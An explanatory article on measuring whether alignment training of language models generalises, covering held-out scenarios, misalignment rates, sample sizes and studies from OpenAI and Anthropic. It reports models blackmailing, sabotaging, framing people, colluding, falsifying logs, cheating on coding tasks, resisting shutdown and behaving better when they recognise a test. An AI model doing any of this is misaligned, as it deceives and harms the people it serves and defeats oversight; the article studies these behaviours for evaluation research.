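# Testing whether alignment training generalises to unseen scenarios, and how many samples a stable score needs

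## What a held-out test of alignment training measures

Alignment training is any stage of training that developers use to make a language model act on stated values or rules. Developers usually write these down first, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a model as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This definition covers both careless advice and a lie that helps the model reach its own goal.

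*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want in every setting where people will use the model. The model therefore has to generalise, which means carrying the trained behaviour into situations that the training left out. To test whether it does, researchers give the model new situations and count the bad responses. Both the situations and the responses are samples from a much larger number of possible ones. A believable claim of generalisation therefore needs situations that are new to the model, and enough of them that the count would not change much with another sample.

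### How developers train values into a model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large, general collection. Alignment training comes afterwards and takes three main forms.

Training on documents is the closest method to pretraining. Developers have a language model write large numbers of articles, stories and essays about the values, or about AI systems that act on them, and the model being trained learns to predict this text, as in pretraining. Researchers call this stage midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the later stages. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, for example, used 230,000 documents, including invented news features and film plots in which an AI faces a choice and takes the aligned action.

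In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model learns to imitate the assistant in conversations where the assistant already behaves as the developers want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Some developers instead use pairs of responses and train the model towards the one that better reflects the value they want it to learn.

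In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader gives each a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run at OpenAI and mixed in a small share of conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction.

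Anthropic combines all three methods on its Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues found that each one lowers the rate of misaligned behaviour in tests unlike the training data.

### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

One set of demonstrations can fit several different rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a value for affordability, a liking for American things, or opinions about cheese alone. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American culture. When tested on other topics, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion,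 while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. A test made up only of cheese questions would have been unlikely to distinguish the two copies.

Baines and colleagues measured the same kind of ambiguity. Their models act as dispatchers who choose a ship for a trading run, either by the rules of a charter or by profit. The researchers trained each model on documents that taught it one of the two motives, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives lead to the same ship. On new cases where the motives lead to different ships, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained model went for profit 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% in the first model and profit-seeking fell to 46% in the second. Asking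 the models about their values would not have revealed this. In conversation, the charter-trained model with the swapped examples still endorsed the charter about as often as the one without them.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the demonstrations all favoured the charter this time, but they covered only five of its seven clauses. The model knew the other two only from documents. The larger of the two models in the main comparison learned the five demonstrated clauses completely and followed the other two 53% of the time, against 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The documents helped, but the model's perfect score on the demonstrated clauses was a poor predictor of its score on the other two.

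*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal, even when the reward in training was the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe training as a search through a large family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. If two functions both score well there but differ elsewhere, the training data doesn't determine which one training produces. That depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers a run starts from. In one example, which needed no training run, they showed a language model ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns,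 the model asked "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fit the rules "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well.

### Held-out and out-of-distribution scenarios

A scenario is one test situation given to the model, such as a single prompt or a long task with tools. A held-out scenario is one that the developers used neither in training nor in choosing between training methods. The second condition matters because a team that tries twenty training methods and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted its method to the test, even if no test scenario entered the training data.

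Held-out scenarios can still closely resemble the training data. If a developer generates a thousand scenarios from one template, trains on nine hundred and holds out the rest, the model will be tested on near-copies of what it has already seen. Researchers call a scenario out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training data, for example in topic, format or the value at stake.

Kutasov and colleagues found that two kinds of training can do equally well on one test of misalignment but differ on another. Anthropic had a test in which a model with a strong goal comes across an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail. The researchers generated training scenarios with a similar structure, and training on their best set of responses cut the misalignment rate on this test from 22% to about 3%. But this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit.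 Training on the advice conversations, in which the user has the dilemma, matched the gain on the test with far less data and also did better on the audit.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report separately how their model did on held-out scenarios of the same type as its training data and on 53 benchmarks with other subjects, tasks and grading methods. It improved on the held-out scenarios, as they had expected. On 44 of the 53 benchmarks, it did better than a baseline that had used the same amount of computing power. The benchmark result is much stronger evidence of generalisation than the held-out result, but the count doesn't show how large or how certain each improvement was.

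A held-out test can vary the value being tested as well as the setting. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on dozens of others. They cite earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an unwanted side effect that a test of empathy alone would miss.

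### From scenario to score

A score on such a test comes out of four steps.

The researchers first write or generate the scenarios. In one widely used scenario, the model runs a company's email account, and the emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair.

The model then responds. It picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same scenario can end in blackmail once and in a polite handover the next time. One sampled response to one scenario is a run. Evaluators usually want several: Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public version of the email test, comes with a results table based on 10 runs. (Some tools call one full pass over all the scenarios an epoch.)

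Next, researchers have to decide whether each response violated the intended values. With thousands of responses, they mostly use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's responses against a rubric. In the typical instructions printed in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the judge rates how well an answer fits human values from 0 to 100, with separate labels for refusals and irrelevant computer code, and must return a number even when unsure. To get a failure rate from such ratings, researchers must also choose a cut-off, which affects the rate. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance is mainly about capability tests and excludes tests of behavioural tendencies, but the advice seems at least as apt for judging values,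 where there is no answer key.

The last step is to average the scores. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, by default averages the runs of each scenario into one scenario score and then averages across scenarios, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. Other rules for combining runs measure different things. If the model misbehaves in 2 of 5 runs of a scenario, averaging gives a failure score of 0.4, a majority vote gives 0, and a rule that counts any failure gives 1. With plain averaging and the same number of runs for each scenario, the final score is the misalignment rate, which is the share of all responses that the judge scored as violating the intended values.

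### What the score estimates

*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true value due to sampling, which is how much scores would typically vary if researchers repeated the study many times with fresh samples. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the method, since any single published interval either contains the true value or doesn't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the common formula for large tests, in which the interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above. For example, a score of 30% with a standard error of 3 percentage points has an interval of about 24% to 36%.

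All this assumes that there is one true value to estimate, and there are two candidates. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, separate "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all potential questions similar to those. For alignment tests the counterparts are two misalignment rates:

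- The fixed-list rate is the rate on exactly these scenarios, if evaluators could run each of them without end.
- The population rate is the rate over the wider population of situations that the list stands for.

The same average can estimate either the fixed-list rate or the population rate, but with different uncertainty. For the fixed-list rate, the only sampling noise comes from the model's responses, and enough runs will shrink it to almost nothing. For the population rate, the estimate also varies with which scenarios are on the list. More runs of the same scenarios don't reduce that variation, so the intervals are wider. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, gives an example from a benchmark of hard science questions, on which some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

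The fixed-list rate is the right target when, for example, a developer wants to know whether a patch removed forty known failures. A claim that alignment training generalised is about the population rate, because it concerns situations that nobody has tested. Miller takes the same view of evaluations in general, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population".

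Alignment tests seldom meet that assumption, because researchers usually write the scenarios or have a model write them, often with a particular failure in mind. The population is then whatever scenarios that process would produce if it continued. Whether those scenarios resemble the situations the model will meet in use is a question of external validity, which a confidence interval does not measure. Kutasov and colleagues say that their best result, Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, describes the current set of tests and does not guarantee the same result in all possible situations.

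### A worked case: 40 scenarios, 5 runs each

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 40 held-out scenarios before and after alignment training. Each test runs every scenario 5 times, giving 200 responses. Before training, the model fails 4 scenarios in all 5 runs and 2 others in 2 of 5 runs each. After training, it fails 2 of the first 4 in every run and no others.

| Scenarios | Failed runs per scenario, before | Failed runs per scenario, after |
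|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All 40 | 24 of 200 (12%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The misalignment rate fell from 12% to 5%, but results changed in only 4 of the 40 scenarios, and all ten remaining failures come from 2 of them. The lower rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the training generalised.

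## Choosing scenarios at increasing distance from the training data

In the worked case, alignment training cut the misalignment rate from 12% to 5%. How strongly this drop shows generalisation depends on how far the 40 scenarios are from the training data. A new scenario can differ in wording, topic, format or the value at stake. As a rough rule of thumb, a change in wording tends to weaken trained behaviour least, followed by topic, format and value.

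### Four distances

The nearest test uses new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, often from the same generator. In their study of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested their model on held-out conversations produced by the same process as the training ones. It scored 0.607 on average, against 0.406 for a baseline without the trait data. Passing this test shows that the training had an effect and that the model didn't just memorise its prompts, but it is weak evidence about which rule the model learned, as with the cheese preferences in model spec midtraining.

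A test on new topics keeps the kind of task the same and changes the subject. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on unsafe answers to medical questions, then asked them about cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and other subjects. The unsafe advice only partly carried over. But models trained to flatter and agree with users on legal questions did so about as often on finance or sport as on law. A change of topic can therefore be almost no test for some behaviours. A pass shows that the behaviour isn't tied to the subject, but it may still depend on the form of the question.

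Format matters because some formats give the model more help than others. A multiple-choice question lists the aligned action, so the model only has to choose it. In a chat, the model has to come up with the aligned response itself. An agentic task, in which the model uses tools over many steps, is harder still because the model may have to notice an ethical problem while working on something else. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) address this with 904 scenarios that include conflicting instructions, simulated tools and multi-turn conversations. In some of them, the user pushes harder only if the model shows an initial weakness. A model that passes in all these formats has shown a fairly robust habit, but only for the value that the scenarios test.

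The most distant scenarios test a value that the training never covered. A pass suggests that training changed something broader than the trained value, although it could also mean that the two values overlap more than they appear to. A failure is harder to interpret, because the developers may not have intended the training to affect the untrained one.

For this reason, some researchers deliberately stop short of untrained values. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as deception and power seeking. For each failure they held out a benchmark that had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but with a different distribution of cases. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction count as two mechanisms under this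 rule, since a fix for one need not work for the other. The held-out cases differed in one or more of three ways:

- New scenarios: for power seeking, the researchers held out a set of text-adventure games.
- A new domain: for hallucination, they moved to checking whether summaries were consistent with their sources.
- A new format: for prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack the model, they moved to an agent with tools.

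The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. But the gains did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of the usual three to five, so varying the benchmarks used for optimisation seems to matter as much as varying those used for testing.

An average over several distances can hide the most important failures. Suppose only two of the 40 scenarios in the worked case involve tools, and they are the two that still fail in every run. The overall failure rate would still be 5%, but the rate with tools would be 100%.

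### Midtraining on stories about AI

OpenAI's midtraining study is the clearest example of an effect that fades with distance from the training data. It took its data from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models learn to misbehave from text about AI. Much of that text describes systems that deceive or seize power, so a model trained on it may come to expect AI assistants to behave that way, and then do so itself.

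Tice and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which an AI in a high-stakes situation takes the aligned action. For another, they added documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some appeal, for example that it would let the AI avoid a shutdown.

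The questions came in two sets. The first was very close to the training data because the researchers had written training documents around its scenarios, an average of about 2,800 aligned documents per question. The second set drew on textbooks about AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents for it.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
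|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| With aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| With misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |

The aligned documents helped about as much on the textbook questions as on the questions they were based on. The misaligned documents had a modest effect on questions close to the training data and none on the textbook questions. The benefit of the aligned documents remained after fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations and preferences. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

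This is good evidence of transfer to new scenarios, but each was a choice between two written options. The models were too weak for realistic tasks with tools. Pretraining was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat with other random seeds.

OpenAI took the same kind of documents to a stronger model and to more distant tests. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions:

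- One trained on about 340 million tokens (word pieces) of documents about aligned AI.
- One trained on the same amount of text about misaligned AI.
- One skipped this stage.

All three models then received the same reasoning training, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents. The models scored about the same on science and programming tests.

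As expected, the model trained with aligned documents did best on the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, and the model trained with misaligned documents did worst. The differences between the models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The seven chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, and blackmail. On five of the seven, the models with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The model with aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the model with misaligned documents did better on the "alignment generalization benchmark", which poses hard trade-offs in twelve domains such as health and law.

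The agentic tests included chances to break rules in secret and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model with aligned documents came first on tests of collusion and falsified logs but last on a test of checking a long document. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

On every chat test, the models trained on aligned or misaligned documents behaved at least as well as the model trained without them. If the researchers had compared only the aligned version with the version trained without documents, they could have reported a modest success at generalisation. The misaligned version shows that the content of the documents probably wasn't the cause. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently during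 reinforcement learning. This is a guess, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for the cases where misaligned documents did better. With only one training run per version, the differences could also be due to chance.

The two studies are consistent with each other. They agree on the direction of the effect where their tests overlap, and the effect disappeared on kinds of chat and agentic behaviour that Tice and colleagues didn't test. The model, the amount of text and the later training all differed between the studies, and any of these could explain the smaller effect in the later study. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that documents might work better earlier in training.

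### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

A second OpenAI team got a much more encouraging result. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model generate conversations, each from a description of a trait and a description of a domain. They used 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm, and 12 domains, from health and law to creative writing and mathematics. A typical conversation makes the trait somewhat hard to uphold. In one, a user wants to push a firmware update to 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes to make their lights look brighter for a VIP visit. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, while the baseline model trained on the standard data alone.

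The average gain over the 53 outside benchmarks was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the 44 improvements were statistically significant, as were 3 declines. On the 16 benchmarks that used data from real users, the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 20 points on the held-out conversations from the training generator. Different benchmarks use different scales, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but here too the effect seems to shrink with distance from the training data.

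Some of the 53 benchmarks cover health, which was also a training domain. To rule out simple overlap, the researchers trained one model without any health or science conversations, and it still improved on health and mental-health tests. They trained another with health conversations as its only trait data, and it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks with no honest solution, its alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is the study's best evidence of transfer to distant scenarios, because these tasks have little in common with health conversations on the surface.

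One reason to discount the results somewhat is that, in a separate set of monitoring tests, the model trained on all the trait data had a misalignment rate of 49.7% on impossible coding tasks, similar to the baseline's 47.3%. A gain on that type of task may therefore depend on the exact test.

The other reason is that a refusal often counts as good behaviour, and the model with all the trait data refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the baseline. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the cases that neither model refused, scores still improved on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average gain was about 0.20 on the seven held-out trait tests and only about 0.06 on the other 13. It almost disappeared on a test of scheming and on a test of deception in the model's written reasoning. The higher refusal rate can't explain the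 whole improvement, but it seems to explain much of it on some of the distant tests.

### Why the two OpenAI results differ

| | OpenAI's midtraining study | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Documents about fictional AI systems | Conversations with users in 12 domains |
| What the model learns to do | Predict the text | Write responses that earn a reward |
| Timing | Before the reasoning training | During reinforcement learning |
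| Main comparison | Aligned, misaligned or no documents | Standard data with equal computing power |
| Result on distant tests | No consistent difference between aligned and misaligned documents | Average gain of 9.1 points |

Harder tests are an unlikely explanation, because both teams used coding tasks with no honest solution and took scheming tests from the same outside work.

The tests were, however, at different distances from the two sets of training data. Most of the benchmarks in the trait study ask the model to respond to a user, which is what it had practised. The model in the midtraining study had read about AI systems and then had to act as one. Distance depends on both the training set and the test, so a benchmark that is far from one method's training data can be fairly close to another's. Distance can't fully explain the results, though, given how the health-only model did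 on code and that Anthropic's ethical-advice conversations also improved behaviour in agentic tests.

Timing probably matters as well. In the midtraining study, the model trained on the documents before a long period of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. During that period, alignment improved on most chat tests, whichever documents the model had trained on. The trait data was part of the reinforcement learning, so no later training diluted its effect.

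The choice of which behaviour to reward also affected the results. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the original model improved significantly on seven. In the midtraining study, by contrast, aligned and misaligned documents mostly produced similar results.

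Neither team varied the material, timing and training method separately. A fair test would teach the same values through documents and through rewarded conversations, at the same stage of training, and run the same benchmarks on both. So far, the results show only that rewarded practice in realistic conversations carried over moderately to realistic tests, while this particular set of stories did not.

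### Transfer to untrained values

Liu and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to map how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or respecting a user's chosen approach. Public preference data contained enough examples to train on 49 of them. For each of the 49, they trained a separate copy of a model on that value alone and measured that copy on all 66, which gave a table of 49 rows by 66 columns. They made eight of these tables, one for each combination of four base models and two training methods.

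The researchers measured each value with scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model has to choose. They started from 2,145 possible pairs of values, dropped those whose two values were too similar, and generated 20 scenarios for each of the remaining 2,029. Quality checks left 11,188 scenarios, or about 340 per value, since each scenario involves two values. A judge model scored how well each choice fitted the value being measured, and the scores were averaged over that value's scenarios to give an alignment score between 0 and 1.

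The transfer score compares the alignment score before training, *a*, with the score after training on a different value, *a′*:

- If the score rose or stayed the same, transfer = (*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).
- If the score fell, transfer = (*a′* − *a*) / *a*.

Suppose a model trained only on honest creative feedback takes a test of respect for users' choices. If training raises its score from 0.60 to 0.70, transfer is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, meaning that training closed a quarter of the gap between its original score and a perfect 1. If training instead lowers the score to 0.45, transfer is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25, meaning that the model lost a quarter of its original score.

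The formula makes values with different starting points comparable, but it also makes the results somewhat less stable. A rise of 0.03 from 0.60 gives a transfer of 0.075, while the same rise from 0.95 gives 0.6, so small errors in a score matter much more when the model was already doing well. The scenarios also force a choice between values, so a gain for one usually means a loss for another. The table shows how training shifts a model's priorities, not whether the model respects a value when nothing competes with it.

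Liu and colleagues then asked whether anyone could have predicted the table before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted the transfer between them. The rank correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and 0 no relation.

A better method used the model's activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. For each value, the researchers collected responses that supported it and responses that went against it, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. When two values had similar differences, training on one tended to raise the other. The correlation was 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. The maximum is below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, but training on one value can raise a second more than training on the second raises the first. The correlation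 is useful for choosing which values to test first, but it leaves most of the variation in transfer unexplained.

Other researchers have tested whether models that score well on one alignment measure also score well on others. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that they usually did, with self-preservation as the main exception. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much weaker pattern across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. Even a strong correlation would not prove that training on one value transfers to others. A company that works hard on honesty probably works hard on other values too, so its models could score well on all of them without any transfer. The experiments with one value at a time are better evidence because they change only the training.

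### Measuring distance before testing

So far, distance has been a judgement about topic, format and value. Research on emergent misalignment offers a way to measure it numerically. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

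Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of this misbehaviour is fairly predictable. They ran the bad training data through the model before fine-tuning it, averaged the activations to find the data's centre, and measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from that centre. After fine-tuning, the prompts nearest the centre got the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

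Format was also a large part of the distance from the training data here. When the researchers presented the same bad content as code instead of advice, misalignment on chat questions was 52.5% lower on average.

The figure of −0.73 slightly overstates how well the method predicts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the noise, and they reported the layer of the network that gave the best result. Single prompts will be harder to predict. The measure also did poorly on small changes. When Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or added random tokens to the end, harmfulness often changed a good deal, but distance predicted almost none of the change, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A refined version did better, but it needed scored responses from the fine-tuned model, so it could not be used to make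 predictions before testing.

Mukherjee and colleagues took a different approach and predicted the rate of a behaviour on a new topic from its rate on the trained topic. They first converted each rate to a position on the standard normal curve, known as a probit, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the relation between two topics was close to a straight line:

new-topic probit = α + β × trained-topic probit

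With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that misbehaves 50% of the time on the trained topic would misbehave about 31% of the time on the new one. If it misbehaves 84% of the time on the trained topic, the predicted rate on the new one is about 54%.

For each pair of topics, roughly the same line fit models of different sizes from different developers. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the line typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. But fitting the line requires training and testing several models on both topics. The line can also change with the training method. For unsafe advice, it became flatter when the researchers trained only the last few layers of the network.

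The three methods can estimate a scenario's distance from the training data in advance, but not well enough to replace the test. They come from experiments on open models trained on a single value or on deliberately bad behaviour. We don't know whether they would have predicted the results of either OpenAI study.

Distance measures are more useful for choosing scenarios. A team could measure how far each candidate scenario is from its training data, check that the final list covers the whole range, and report the misalignment rate separately for near and far scenarios. This would be a helpful check on human judgement, since the descriptions of two values turned out to be a poor guide to transfer between them. The test could still miss conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains some cue from its training. Scenarios without that cue will not reveal the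 problem at any distance.

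## Checking that the test was not trained on or recognised

Scenarios that look far from the training data can still give a misleadingly good score. The developers may have built some of the training data to resemble the test. They may have used the test to compare so many training methods that the best score is partly luck. Or the model may recognise the test and behave better in it than it would with real users. Each of these lowers the misalignment rate more on the test than in ordinary use, so a low rate on the test isn't enough to show that the training generalised.

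### Training data built to resemble the test

The clearest evidence on training close to the test comes from Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues trained on material much like their own test and then on very different material. The test averaged results from three honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

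The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios very similar to the test and used a judge model to keep about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these responses only reduced the misalignment rate to 15%.

They then changed the reasoning in the responses. While sampling, they added an instruction to the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and work openly within the rules. They removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the temptation. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

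| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, assistant also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers consider the near-test training risky because it did not help on the broader audit, so it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on the near-test scenarios and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the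 controlled experiments.

The advice conversations, which did better on the audit, contain no tools, yet 3 million tokens of them matched the gain from 85 million tokens of near-test data. The researchers had Claude write a user's question based on part of Anthropic's constitution, improve the question, answer it, and rewrite the answer to fit the constitution more closely. The misalignment rate was 2% when they skipped improving the question, which is within the margin of error of the full method, but 19% when they skipped the final rewrite, which is hardly better than no training. The subject of the conversations therefore did little by itself, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

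Training on documents also generalised. In another experiment, training on a large set of texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the researchers had not designed the stories to address blackmail. In a separate comparison, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers guarded against leakage by using models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. But the honeypots were not fully held out, because the team used honeypot scores to compare the many datasets it tried. A fall from 22% to 1% is too large for lucky selection to explain, but small differences between the best datasets are less reliable.

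Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. Anthropic's auditing can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models. The team doesn't fully understand why some of the methods work, and other companies may get different results with their own models and training systems. Good reinforcement learning is still necessary, because these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

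Knowledge of a test can also leak in through a model that helps develop what is being tested. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives an example from outside alignment, involving harnesses, the code that supplies a model's prompts and tools. A stronger model improved the harnesses without access to several types of task in the ALFWorld benchmark. The harnesses still scored almost perfectly on those types, because the stronger model had put its own knowledge of the benchmark into them. Alignment developers often have a language model write their training data, and any knowledge that model has of the test could enter the data in the same way.

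### Choosing methods by their test score

Choosing among many methods by their test score can produce a large apparent gain by luck alone. Suppose a developer tries 20 methods that all have a true misalignment rate of 10%, on a test with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest score will average about 6.3%, which is about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate. With 150 methods, the lowest score will average about 4.7%. The developer would seem to have halved the misalignment rate even though all the methods were equally good. In practice the effect is usually somewhat smaller, because methods tested on the same scenarios share some of their error.

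The method that scores best in a comparison often owes part of its score to luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A single new test of the winning method removes this bias. *AutoLR* (2026), a paper on automated research for recommender systems, distinguishes it from the overfitting that builds up when researchers keep designing new methods after looking at results on the same data. The paper also describes a "ratchet", in which a lucky method becomes the baseline for later methods, so that one error affects all later work.

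It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, which found little evidence of substantial overfitting even though entrants repeatedly scored their models on the same public test set. Other researchers built new versions of two standard image-recognition tests, and accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images, and little of it to overfitting.

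Alignment tests are probably more vulnerable than image tests to overfitting through reuse. They often have tens or hundreds of scenarios, while image tests have thousands of pictures, and developers can read the failures and write training data to fix them. Some theoretical work also suggests that overfitting through reuse is harder when a test has many possible answers, and alignment scores often have only two, acceptable or not.

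The study in which AI agents invented training methods against ten kinds of failure shows how to keep selection and testing apart. In a version of that study titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe three kinds of test for each failure:

| Test | What the researchers chose with it |
|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise | The top-ranked method |
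| One held-out benchmark | Which of the leading methods went on to the audit and to larger models |
| Petri, an open-ended audit | Nothing |

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising and saw their scores, but never saw the test questions. The held-out data was stored where they could not access it, and a monitoring model checked their code before each training run. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the optimised benchmarks. This mean is zero if there is no improvement on even one benchmark, so a method could not get a high overall score by doing very well on a single test.

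The top methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (exploiting flawed goals) of the gap to a perfect score on the optimised benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that these percentages are biased upwards because each top method was selected from roughly 150 per failure. The gains on the ten held-out benchmarks do not have this bias, because the researchers chose the method that ranked first on the other benchmarks. The percentages above do not apply to these held-out gains, and the main results show their size only in a chart.

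Some of the held-out benchmarks were also fairly close to the optimised ones. For privacy, Chen and colleagues held out questions on European data-protection law, but the agents optimised against other questions from the same benchmark. The audit is more demanding. One model invents new scenarios and talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and a judge scores the conversation's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

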